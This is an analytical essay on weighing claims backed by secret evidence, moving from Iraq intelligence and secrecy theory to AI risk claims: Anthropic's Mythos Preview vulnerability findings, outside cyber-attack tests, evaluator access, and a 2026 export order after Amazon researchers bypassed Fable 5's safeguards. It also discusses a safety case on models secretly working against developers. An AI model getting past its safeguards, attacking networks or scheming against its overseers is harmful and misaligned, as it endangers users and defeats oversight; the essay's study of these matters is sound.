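1. *Did anyone with access to the evidence disagree, and what is their expertise?* The Energy Department's view of the aluminium tubes deserved more weight than the number of agencies on the other side. A lack of dissent is only mildly reassuring. Senator Bob Graham accepted the claim about biological weapons partly because no agency had disputed it.

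2. *How confident are the analysts, and why?* The answer should include roughly how many independent sources they have and whether anyone has questioned them in person. "High confidence" alone would have misled the public about Iraq, because the agencies had high confidence in its chemical weapons and almost no information about them.

3. *Has an outsider examined the evidence, and was she free to say that it was weak?* The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did this for the 54 supposed terrorist plots. A reviewer's approval is worth most when she had the time and expertise to find a mistake and something to gain by reporting it.

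4. *What finding would show that the claim is false?* An official should answer this before anyone starts looking. Otherwise he can explain away an empty site, as Colin Powell did over the mobile laboratories.

5. *When will the evidence be released, and who will decide?* A promise to publish "when it is safe" means little if the official who made the claim also decides what is safe.

British ministers showed the weakness of such promises when they refused to release the minutes of Cabinet discussions about invading Iraq. They used a veto meant for exceptional circumstances, according to *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), an essay by the Leiden philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska on the Blog of the APA. The Information Commissioner, who enforces Britain's freedom of information law, objected that ministers would always call the most important Cabinet minutes exceptional. He could hardly see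 how the public would learn of the most significant Cabinet meetings in less than 30 years if ministers kept using the veto this way.

People can ask these questions only if they know that something is missing. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) calls a secret "shallow" if the public knows that officials are withholding something, and "deep" if the public does not suspect it. Most secrets fall in between. An official who says "if you could see what I have seen" is keeping a shallow secret, because his audience knows it exists and can press him about it. But readers of the CIA's 2002 white paper had little reason to suspect that the doubters about the tubes included the government's own centrifuge experts, so that secret was much deeper. An official who answers the first question makes such a secret shallower without publishing the evidence.

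Officials will learn to prepare good-sounding answers. The fourth question is probably the hardest to evade, because rehearsing a statement about confidence is easier than faking a test that might prove them wrong. A refusal to answer is also evidence, though sometimes weak. If naming the specialists who disagreed would reveal nothing about a source, an official with a strong case has little reason to withhold their names.

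### Secrecy that voters can approve

An official will answer more honestly if he expects somebody to catch a dishonest answer. Political theorists have debated for decades whether a democracy can create that expectation when voters cannot see what the official is doing.

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, thought the conflict between secrecy and accountability "arises within the idea of the democratic process itself". Citizens need information to hold a government to account, but some policies they want would fail if everyone knew the details. In 1996 he and Amy Gutmann proposed that a government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is keeping the details secret. Citizens can then decide in advance whether they approve of the policy and review the details after it has been carried out.

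The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the simple example of police who cannot announce the date of a raid on the mafia. But voters can decide whether to allow surprise raids, and can ask afterwards how a particular raid went.

The test works less well for a disputed claim of fact. In 2002 American voters could debate whether to attack a country that was secretly building a nuclear bomb. But they could not sensibly approve the war without knowing whether Iraq was building one, and that was the hidden detail. Thompson acknowledged the general difficulty, writing that there was "no substitute for the consideration of particulars". Later review can uncover a mistake about such a fact, but only after the country has fought the war.

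Rahul Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), doubts that Thompson's approach can restrain an unwilling government even when the policy is public. To explain why something must stay secret, officials may have to reveal part of it, so somebody has to decide how much explanation is safe. In practice the executive branch, the body under suspicion, decides. Sagar compares relying on its estimate of the harm from disclosure to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence". His example is the American intelligence budget. For most of the previous half century, officials had refused to publish even the total, saying this could endanger sources and methods. The CIA disclosed the totals for 1997 and 1998, but then the refusals resumed. In late 2007 the government began publishing a total again after Congress required it, so public pressure can sometimes overcome such refusals.

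A government may even need to hide the existence of a document. American agencies sometimes answer a request for a document by neither confirming nor denying that they have it, which is called a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry partly answers Sagar, because a legislature can still debate the rule for when agencies may give this reply and set up procedures to check how they use it. Citizens would still depend on whoever carries out those checks.

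### Overseers and leakers

If citizens cannot see the evidence, legislators or judges can examine it for them. Sagar thinks this moves the problem of trust to a different group of people. The executive branch controls what the overseers see and may tell its critics the least. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned from the press that President George W. Bush had authorized wiretapping without warrants.

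Better access would not remove Sagar's main objection. A member of an ordinary committee who thinks her colleagues are hiding something can tell voters, but a member of a secret committee may not disclose the evidence on her own authority. A committee controlled by the President's party may protect him, while one controlled by his opponents may use the secrets to damage him. Voters can't tell which is happening because they can't see the committee's work. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Sagar kept this view in his later book, arguing that overseers who work in secret would come under suspicion themselves.

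Sagar thinks democracies depend on leaks to discover abuses of secrecy in time. A leaker does not need the executive branch's cooperation, but he usually stays anonymous, and readers cannot judge his motives or examine his evidence. Before the Iraq war, Judith Miller of *The New York Times* used anonymous sources in stories that helped make the case for invading, while Knight Ridder's reporters used anonymous sources to question it. A reader who trusted leaks had no good way to choose between them. Competing journalists exposed the weaknesses in Miller's reporting, which Sagar takes as a sign that rival newspapers can check one another, but they did so only after the invasion.

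He also thinks leaks lack democratic legitimacy, because nobody elected the leaker or the reporter to decide which secrets the country can safely give up. But a government could not legalize leaking in general without letting some officials publish what it had told others to protect.

Sagar is right that neither overseers nor leakers give citizens full grounds for trust. But his standard, a "good and sufficient reason" to believe an overseer, is demanding. Citizens can learn something from an overseer they only partly trust. If an opposition senator who wants to embarrass the President reads the file and endorses his claim, that is good evidence for it, because she would have been much less likely to endorse a weak case. An endorsement from the President's closest ally adds little, since the ally might have given it even if the case were weak.

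### Disclosure after the fact

A government that will eventually have to publish its evidence has a reason to be careful now, which can make its claims more reliable even before publication. In the invented example, suppose the less careful official knew that investigators would open his files in five years, and so raised false alarms about 30 per cent of innocent countries instead of 50. His word would then raise the listener's estimate from 30 per cent to about 56, instead of 44.

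Political scientist Michael Colaresi argues that governments also gain from later review of their secrets. *A Boom with Review* (Colaresi 2012) studied democracies with institutions for examining national security decisions afterwards, such as freedom of information laws that cover security, legislatures with powers to investigate, and a free press. It used a statistical model that infers the strength of contestants from who beats whom. Democracies with these institutions were more likely to win international disputes than those without them, and they inflicted more casualties on their enemies. According to *Democracy, Transparency and Secrecy in Crisis*, Colaresi's 2014 book found that they also spent more on their armed forces and had more public support for military action. His explanation is that such governments can keep secrets now because the public expects to learn them later.

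These results make it harder to argue that oversight weakens a country, but they do not show that governments with strong oversight make truer claims. The United States defeated Iraq's army within weeks in 2003 after making a false claim, and a count of victories would not reveal the error. Countries with good oversight may also be better governed in other ways that help them win. *Democracy, Transparency and Secrecy in Crisis* says no one had shown that these countries could keep more of their foreign policy secret, which Colaresi's explanation requires. Helga Hernes, a former head of the Norwegian parliament's oversight committee, adds that such committees mostly deal with surveillance of a country's own citizens and rarely with foreign policy. If so, they may do little to discourage false claims about foreign threats.

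Governments can also delay disclosure for too long. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham favoured opening secret files once publication could do no more harm, but he admitted that it was hardly possible to set a date for files on defence and foreign affairs. Sagar points out that a later government may keep its predecessor's secrets for reasons of its own. In 2001 George W. Bush issued an order that let a sitting president withhold the papers of former presidents, shortly before Ronald Reagan's were due for release. Historians expected Reagan's papers to cover the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, and to mention Bush's father and senior members of Bush's own administration.

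Even prompt disclosure may not lead to punishment. The Senate Intelligence Committee published its criticism of the Iraq assessments in July 2004, and voters re-elected Bush that November. Some of them may have minded the error but cared more about keeping his party in power. An official who expects to go unpunished has less to fear from an inquiry. An official may also be sincerely mistaken, in which case the prospect of an inquiry will help only if it makes him recheck his evidence.

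### How far should outsiders defer?

Sagar, though he doubts overseers, gives one of the best arguments for taking secret evidence seriously. A citizen who agrees that her government must keep some intelligence secret contradicts herself if she ignores intelligence just because it is secret. If she always ignored it, intelligence agencies would be useless to her, however good their information was. Scepticism also harms people when the threat is real. In early 2022, French and German officials trusted their own reasoning about Vladimir Putin over American warnings they could not fully examine, and they were wrong.

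*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (Mokrosinska, 2018) defends the government's right to keep secrets. Voters authorize a government to make decisions within certain limits, and those decisions bind them even if they don't examine each one. People are bound by many laws they have never read. Mokrosinska argues that voters can therefore authorize secret policies too, provided that they set the limits and somebody can hold officials to them. This is a good reason not to go looking for a legitimate secret, but it isn't a reason to believe what officials say about it.

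One reason not to defer is that the people making the claim also control most of what a listener would use to judge them. They choose which evidence to publish and decide how much harm publishing the rest would do. They can also say that the emergency leaves no time for the usual checks. In her 2026 essay, Mokrosinska argues that no rule can reliably contain such appeals to necessity. If a law permits exceptional secrecy only above a certain level of danger, a government facing an unforeseen threat can argue that the level is too high for this case, and the next government can do the same. She thinks the public may approve of a particular secret afterwards but can't do so beforehand, and that it eventually needs to find out what officials did.

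Officials also keep far more secret than they need to. According to the National Security Archive (2016), Tom Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission and read its classified intelligence on al-Qaeda, said that three quarters of the classified material he saw should not have been classified. Tom Blanton, the Archive's director, thought the figure for historical records was nearer 90 per cent. These are experienced readers' impressions rather than careful counts, and a document can be needlessly secret and still accurate. But if they are even roughly right, an official who says he can show nothing is often mistaken. Listeners should press him for the parts he could safely release before they give him the benefit of the doubt.

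The Iraq case shows that officials sometimes raise false alarms, so a listener should not defer to them completely. She should not dismiss every secret claim either, because the warnings about Cuba and Ukraine suggest that officials are more likely to announce real threats than nonexistent ones. She has to judge how reliable each official is, and a rough judgment is enough when the official is asking for a minor precaution. Supporting a war requires a much better one, and if officials will not give her enough information to form it, she has good reason to withhold her support.

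## Which AI risk claims rest on evidence that developers and safety groups withhold?

When AI developers and research groups withhold evidence for a claim about danger, they usually do so because it could help someone cause harm, because competitors could use it, or because publishing it might speed up the development of more powerful AI. A developer may have more than one of these reasons, and readers often can't tell which one led it to withhold the evidence.

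To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers ask it questions whose correct answers would help that person. The testers have good reason to hide those questions and answers, but they could still describe how they ran the test and what score would have worried them. Yet *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) says that developers almost never publish their procedure or explain their danger threshold when they summarize such tests.

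A software flaw is usually dangerous for a shorter time. Until its maintainers fix it, attackers can use a detailed description as instructions. Once users have installed the fix, the finder can publish the details and outsiders can check the claim.

Commercial secrecy may have no end date. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the model's size, training data and training method secret, citing competition and safety. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a Stanford index that gave AI companies an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency in 2025. No major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its models. A model that has already seen the answers may score well on a test of dangerous skills without having those skills. Undisclosed overlap can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, or safer if the overlap is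 with a safety test.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it withheld the full model and published a research paper, sample texts and a much smaller version. Readers could judge the samples, and OpenAI disclosed that the best-known one, a news story about unicorns, was the best of ten attempts. But outsiders could not test whether the full model would cause the predicted harm.

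OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime it let a few research groups study the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell found that readers rated the full model's articles 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.07 for a version about a quarter its size. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Still, OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

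The outcome of GPT-2's release doesn't settle whether OpenAI's warning was a false alarm, though sceptics often cite it as one. OpenAI had warned only that misuse was possible, and people who use a model to write spam seldom announce it. But delaying the release of the full-sized model could not have protected anyone for long, because in August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

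### Secrecy by default at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control, withheld research for a different reason. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results secret unless it specifically decided to release them. Nate Soares, its director at the time, worried that a better understanding of how AI could reason might help others build more powerful systems before anyone knew how to make them safe. He also believed researchers would think more freely if they did not have to keep asking whether an idea was safe to share.

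MIRI's secrecy policy made its work very hard to judge. A group with a dangerous discovery and a group with no discoveries would both have published nothing, so donors couldn't tell which they were funding. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had begun in 2017, much of it secret, had largely failed. By 2024 it was concentrating on policy and public communication. Outsiders know about the failure only because MIRI admitted it, and they still can't tell whether the secrecy kept anything dangerous from spreading.

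MIRI's warnings about AI did not depend on these secret results. Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued their case in public, including in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so readers can judge it on its merits. Readers needed the secret research to judge the separate claim that MIRI was making useful progress on the problem.

### What Anthropic claimed about Claude Mythos Preview

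On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic said that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, "many of them critical", including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave about 50 organizations, including Microsoft and Apple, access to the model so that they could repair important software first. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues later wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and combine them.

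Anthropic published technical details only for flaws that maintainers had already fixed. More than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, and it argued that describing them would be irresponsible. As DeepLearning.AI pointed out in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not yet reported how many of the flaws had been confirmed. The public therefore saw details of less than one per cent of the findings and could not tell whether those were typical.

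### How the hash commitments work

Anthropic has since given outsiders a way to check some of its secret findings later. It uses hash commitments, which are published digital fingerprints of hidden documents. Anthropic (2026) lists them in a public ledger, and the process works like this:

1. Anthropic records the details of a flaw.
2. It runs them through SHA-3-512, a public formula that turns any document into a string of 128 characters called a hash. The same document always produces the same hash, but changing one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the hash to the document.
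3. Anthropic publishes the hash and a date, but keeps the details secret.
4. After reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers, it adds the date of discovery and any ratings of how severe the flaw is.
5. When the agreed period of secrecy ends, it names the software and the type of flaw. Anyone can then run the published details through the same formula and see whether the hashes match.

A match proves that Anthropic had those exact details by the time the hash became public, so it can't have made up the finding afterwards or copied it from a later publication. But the "date committed" in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company acknowledges that it can be earlier than the day the company computed or listed the hash. To prove the date, an outsider would need an independent copy of the ledger, such as one saved by a web archive.

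A matching hash does not prove that the flaw is real or severe, or that a model rather than a person found it, because a false report has a hash too. A dishonest company could also publish thousands of hashes and reveal only the documents that made it look good. Anthropic makes this harder by keeping withdrawn entries in the ledger, marked as withdrawn. But the ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. On 2 November 2026 it had 7,349 entries, while Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. The ledger can't show whether the other 30,000 or so were mostly real or mostly false alarms.

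### The counts in November 2026

Anthropic also publishes running totals. The figures for 2 November were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the candidates they reviewed, but that rate may not apply to the roughly five in six that have had no outside review. The reviewed candidates were not a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to the most severe ones. Only 16 per cent of all candidates would be real if the unreviewed ones were all false alarms, while nearly 36,000 would be real if the unreviewed ones were as reliable as the reviewed ones.

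The firms also work for Anthropic, and they count a flaw as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. Maintainers had fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic had sent them 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without the outside check, so some of those may be false alarms.

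The 6,009 confirmed flaws make it hard to argue that Anthropic made up its findings. But the totals cover every Claude model, every level of severity and a full year of searching, so they don't show that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws by April, which was the original claim.

Outsiders can examine the flaws that Anthropic has revealed, and some were serious. One let attackers forge security certificates that wolfSSL, a library for encrypting internet connections, would accept for any site. Another let attackers run their own code, without logging in, on computers using the FreeBSD operating system. Anthropic also lists flaws of low severity.

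### The critics' objections

Ten days after the announcement, security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel". In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, they asked how often Mythos reported flaws that did not exist. Researchers had found that similar models that caught nearly every real flaw also reported plausible but nonexistent ones in correct code. Experts would still have to sort through such a model's reports.

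Anthropic disclosed that its contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that Anthropic had extrapolated from these few reviews to "thousands" of severe flaws. The main weakness, though, was that outsiders did not know how Anthropic had chosen the reports. If the sample was random, 198 reviews were enough to show that the true rate of agreement probably lay between about 84 and 93 per cent.

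Some of the article's other objections are stronger. Anthropic itself says that a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, one of its showcase examples, was not critical and would be hard to exploit. In a test on about 7,000 open-source projects, Mythos caused about 600 crashes but found only 10 severe flaws. The article also said that Mythos could not exploit the flaws it found in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. That objection is now weaker, because Anthropic has since revealed two Linux flaws that it says let an ordinary user gain higher privileges.

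Critics also questioned whether Mythos was much better than other models. Schneier and Lie noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. But Aisle gave its models the relevant pieces of code, and spotting a flaw in a short passage is easier than finding it in a whole program. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports another objection, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This weakens the case that Mythos was uniquely dangerous, but its skills could still be harmful.

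Tom's Hardware also suspected a sales pitch, since Anthropic wants large companies and governments as customers. It compared the announcement with OpenAI's behaviour in 2019. A commercial motive is a good reason to demand evidence, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. Anthropic also gave up some immediate sales by restricting the model.

### Tests by outsiders

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, so its results did not depend on Anthropic's secret list of flaws. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up" from earlier ones, at a time when AI systems were already improving quickly at cyber tasks.

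The model solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The model was also the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no security monitoring and nobody defending it, so the result does not show whether the model could take over a well-defended company's network.

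In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from three successes to six on the first simulation. Completing the second simulation at all is better evidence of improvement.

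Some software makers could check the findings directly. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla's engineers could read their own code and had no reason to fix flaws that weren't there, so their fixes are good evidence that the model found real problems, though not that all 271 were dangerous.

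The outside tests and repairs are strong evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. They are weaker evidence that Anthropic was right to restrict it, because that also depends on how quickly attackers would have used the model and how much the delay helped defenders.

### Who sees the evidence now?

Developers share evidence that they withhold from the public with some *cleared reviewers*, outsiders who must keep it confidential. Each reviewer usually sees only part of the evidence. The six security firms that work with Anthropic see details of the flaws they check. Other evaluators test a model before its release but may learn little about how the developer built it.

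These evaluators often have only "black-box" access, which means they can question a model and read its answers but can't examine its internal workings. They also tend to have only days for testing. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

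Evaluators with little time or access may miss a dangerous ability because they don't find the right way to draw it out. They may also exaggerate one because they can't rerun a surprising test or find out what caused the result. But evaluators with deeper access, who can retrain a model or study its safety filters, could leak ways to defeat those filters, and developers need staff to supervise their work. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these problems with measures other industries already use, such as supervised reading rooms and temporary accounts.

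Developers usually negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator, and the public rarely sees the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers can strongly influence what evaluators test, when they test it and what they publish. A reader of a favourable report may therefore be unable to tell whether the evaluator found nothing worrying or agreed to leave something out.

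Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The best current practice reaches only the first, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet has the technical means to do this. (Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that carry out or promote such audits, so they have an interest in seeing more of them.)

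Some reviewers check a developer's written argument rather than its model. Under a policy it updated in April 2026, Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models and gives external reviewers less redacted private versions. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has reviewed some of these reports. Vishwarupe and colleagues call Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview the most cooperative example available, but note that key sections of its public risk report remained redacted.

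Reviewers can sometimes find serious problems without secret evidence. Google DeepMind published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, mostly using public documents. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), DeepMind had assumed that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause such harm. The reviewers gave the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 as a counterexample, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth.

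The reviewers couldn't tell exactly which system the argument covered, which Google teams would use it, or whether DeepMind had relied on the argument when deciding to release the model. DeepMind could probably have answered most of these questions without revealing how to build Gemini.

### Confidential filings in California

State officials receive some information that the public does not. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires some developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The requirement covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must send the summaries every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from California's public records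 law.

The developers must also publish their safety policies and a report on each new frontier model, but they can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require them to routinely send the full version to the state. Officials may therefore know about a risk the public has not heard of, yet have only the developer's summary of the tests.

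SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers. Honest mistakes with reasonable grounds are exempt. The penalty is small for companies of this size, but the state can investigate a false claim and demand records, so developers have some reason to check their evidence before making a claim.

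### Limiting what secret evidence can support

Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed in May 2026 that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, should match the strength of a safety claim to the evidence that researchers disclose. They would have researchers list each safety claim in a paper and place its evidence in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What it can support |
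|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | A full scientific claim |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified claim |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only |

A developer that refused to show its tests even to a confidential panel could still mention the tests, but could not use them to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or safe enough to release.

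In the proposal's invented example, researchers claim that a model gives too little help with weapons to cross a danger threshold. A panel reads all 2,400 secret test questions and accepts the claim, but publishes its reservations. The panel notes that the automated grader disagreed with human graders about 8 per cent of the time, that the testers did not let the model work as an agent that carries out tasks with tools, and that they did not check whether it behaved differently because it recognized a test. Readers would learn a good deal about the strength of the evidence from these reservations without seeing the questions.

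Panels of this kind would be expensive. A trial of only five papers would take 200 to 300 hours of experts' time, and a partner such as a government institute would have to provide secure facilities. Few people have the right expertise, and many of those who do have ties to the companies they would judge. The plan would bar reviewers with recent links to a developer, which would shrink the pool further. A panel member could also leak dangerous material.

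A conference can set rules only for the papers it accepts. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on its own website, where these tiers would not have applied. Under the rule, a developer also could not establish that its model had crossed a threshold if the evidence was too hazardous to show even to a confidential panel, and this would hold even when the danger was real. That is reasonable for a scientific paper, but a government deciding whether to take a cheap precaution might still want to act on the warning.

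### Named committees for hazardous evidence

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes that a committee decide whether evidence is too dangerous to publish, and that its members sign the decision. The committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study and at least one outside expert. A company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team when the knowledge was proprietary, but would still need a named external reviewer for important safety claims. Claims used to justify releasing a model would require a permanent committee that keeps minutes.

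The committee members would record who might misuse the evidence, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or limited access would prevent it, how much they had decided to release, and when they would reconsider. A public log would show the kind of material they had withheld and the review date, but not the material itself. Anyone could appeal to a second committee, and at least half its members would have to be new to the case.

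Researchers would then be unable to withhold evidence indefinitely by calling it hazardous. But the lead researcher would still sit on the first committee and might want to hide a weak result. An outsider making an appeal would also have to argue, without having seen the evidence, that it was safe to release. Naming the members makes them answerable for their decision, though it could expose them to pressure from an employer or threats from people who want the material.

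Navaie acknowledges that the committees, paperwork and independent checks would take time and money, and that a company adopting them alone would move more slowly than its competitors. He therefore suggests that conferences or regulators require them, and that funders spend 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets on attempts to disprove important claims. None of the ten safety papers in his pilot study cited an independent check of its main result. With such a small sample, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28 per cent, and he chose and coded the papers himself. Nobody has tested whether his rules would make safety claims more accurate.

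## When do governments make claims about AI on undisclosed evidence?

Governments themselves sometimes base claims about AI on evidence they withhold, and the Iraq precedent applies directly to these claims. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models on national security grounds, and Anthropic withdrew both worldwide the same evening. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out.

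### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems that blocked requests for help with hacking. Government testers had tried these safeguards before the release. A source close to Anthropic said the government did not object to the release, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

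On the evening of 11 June, according to Axios's unnamed sources, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that they did not describe.

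A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Reporters soon obtained the letter. In it, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military intelligence uses he meant.

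Export law may have shaped his wording more than his evidence did. One of the two provisions he cited lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Officials who wanted to use it had to allege that risk, even if something else had alarmed them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some support for the allegation in what the public already knew about the models' hacking abilities. But the firm calls it unprecedented to restrict all foreigners worldwide on those grounds.

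### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. The company had also read a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the flaws found with the technique were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

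Unlike the first statement, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, reports that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

Anthropic had an interest in playing the report down, but it also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions software defenders normally ask. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* says that Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, also reviewed the research and agreed with Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the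 government to lift the restrictions. The letter is weaker evidence than the two experts' opinions, since most of its signers had probably not read the report.

The government had a reasonable reply. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell below the level of Mythos. On that view, the danger was the powerful model behind the safeguards, so a gap in them was worrying even if the first people to exploit it found nothing new. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, not how much a skilled attacker could have got. Anthropic answers that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and that thousands of hours of testing had found no way to defeat the safeguards broadly.

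On 26 June the Commerce Department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw and DW describes. In public, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

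The quick settlement doesn't show whether the alarm was justified. Officials might have lifted the controls because Anthropic had fixed a serious weakness, or because they had overreacted to a minor one. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own specialists thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

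### Was the evidence classified?

The evidence that outsiders know about was probably private rather than classified. Officials cited national security, but information can concern national security without being classified. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, its private way of notifying a particular company that it needs a licence. It routinely withholds such letters from the public without classifying them. Amazon's report came from a private company's researchers, and Anthropic could hardly have passed it to an outside expert if it had been classified.

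The government may have had other evidence. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's export control bureau, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reported that when asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI handled assessments. He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns.

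Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with the timetable, because less than a day passed between Amazon's first call and Lutnick's letter. Officials either evaluated the new report very quickly or relied on earlier tests, after which they had apparently let Anthropic go ahead with the release. Either is possible, but Kessler did not make clear which happened, what the evaluation found or whether any of it was classified.

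Kessler also said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary export licence applications but do not have to approve letters of this kind. In 2002 the main doubts about Iraq's aluminium tubes came from State and Energy. Under the procedure Kessler described, officials can act before anyone in those departments has had a chance to disagree.

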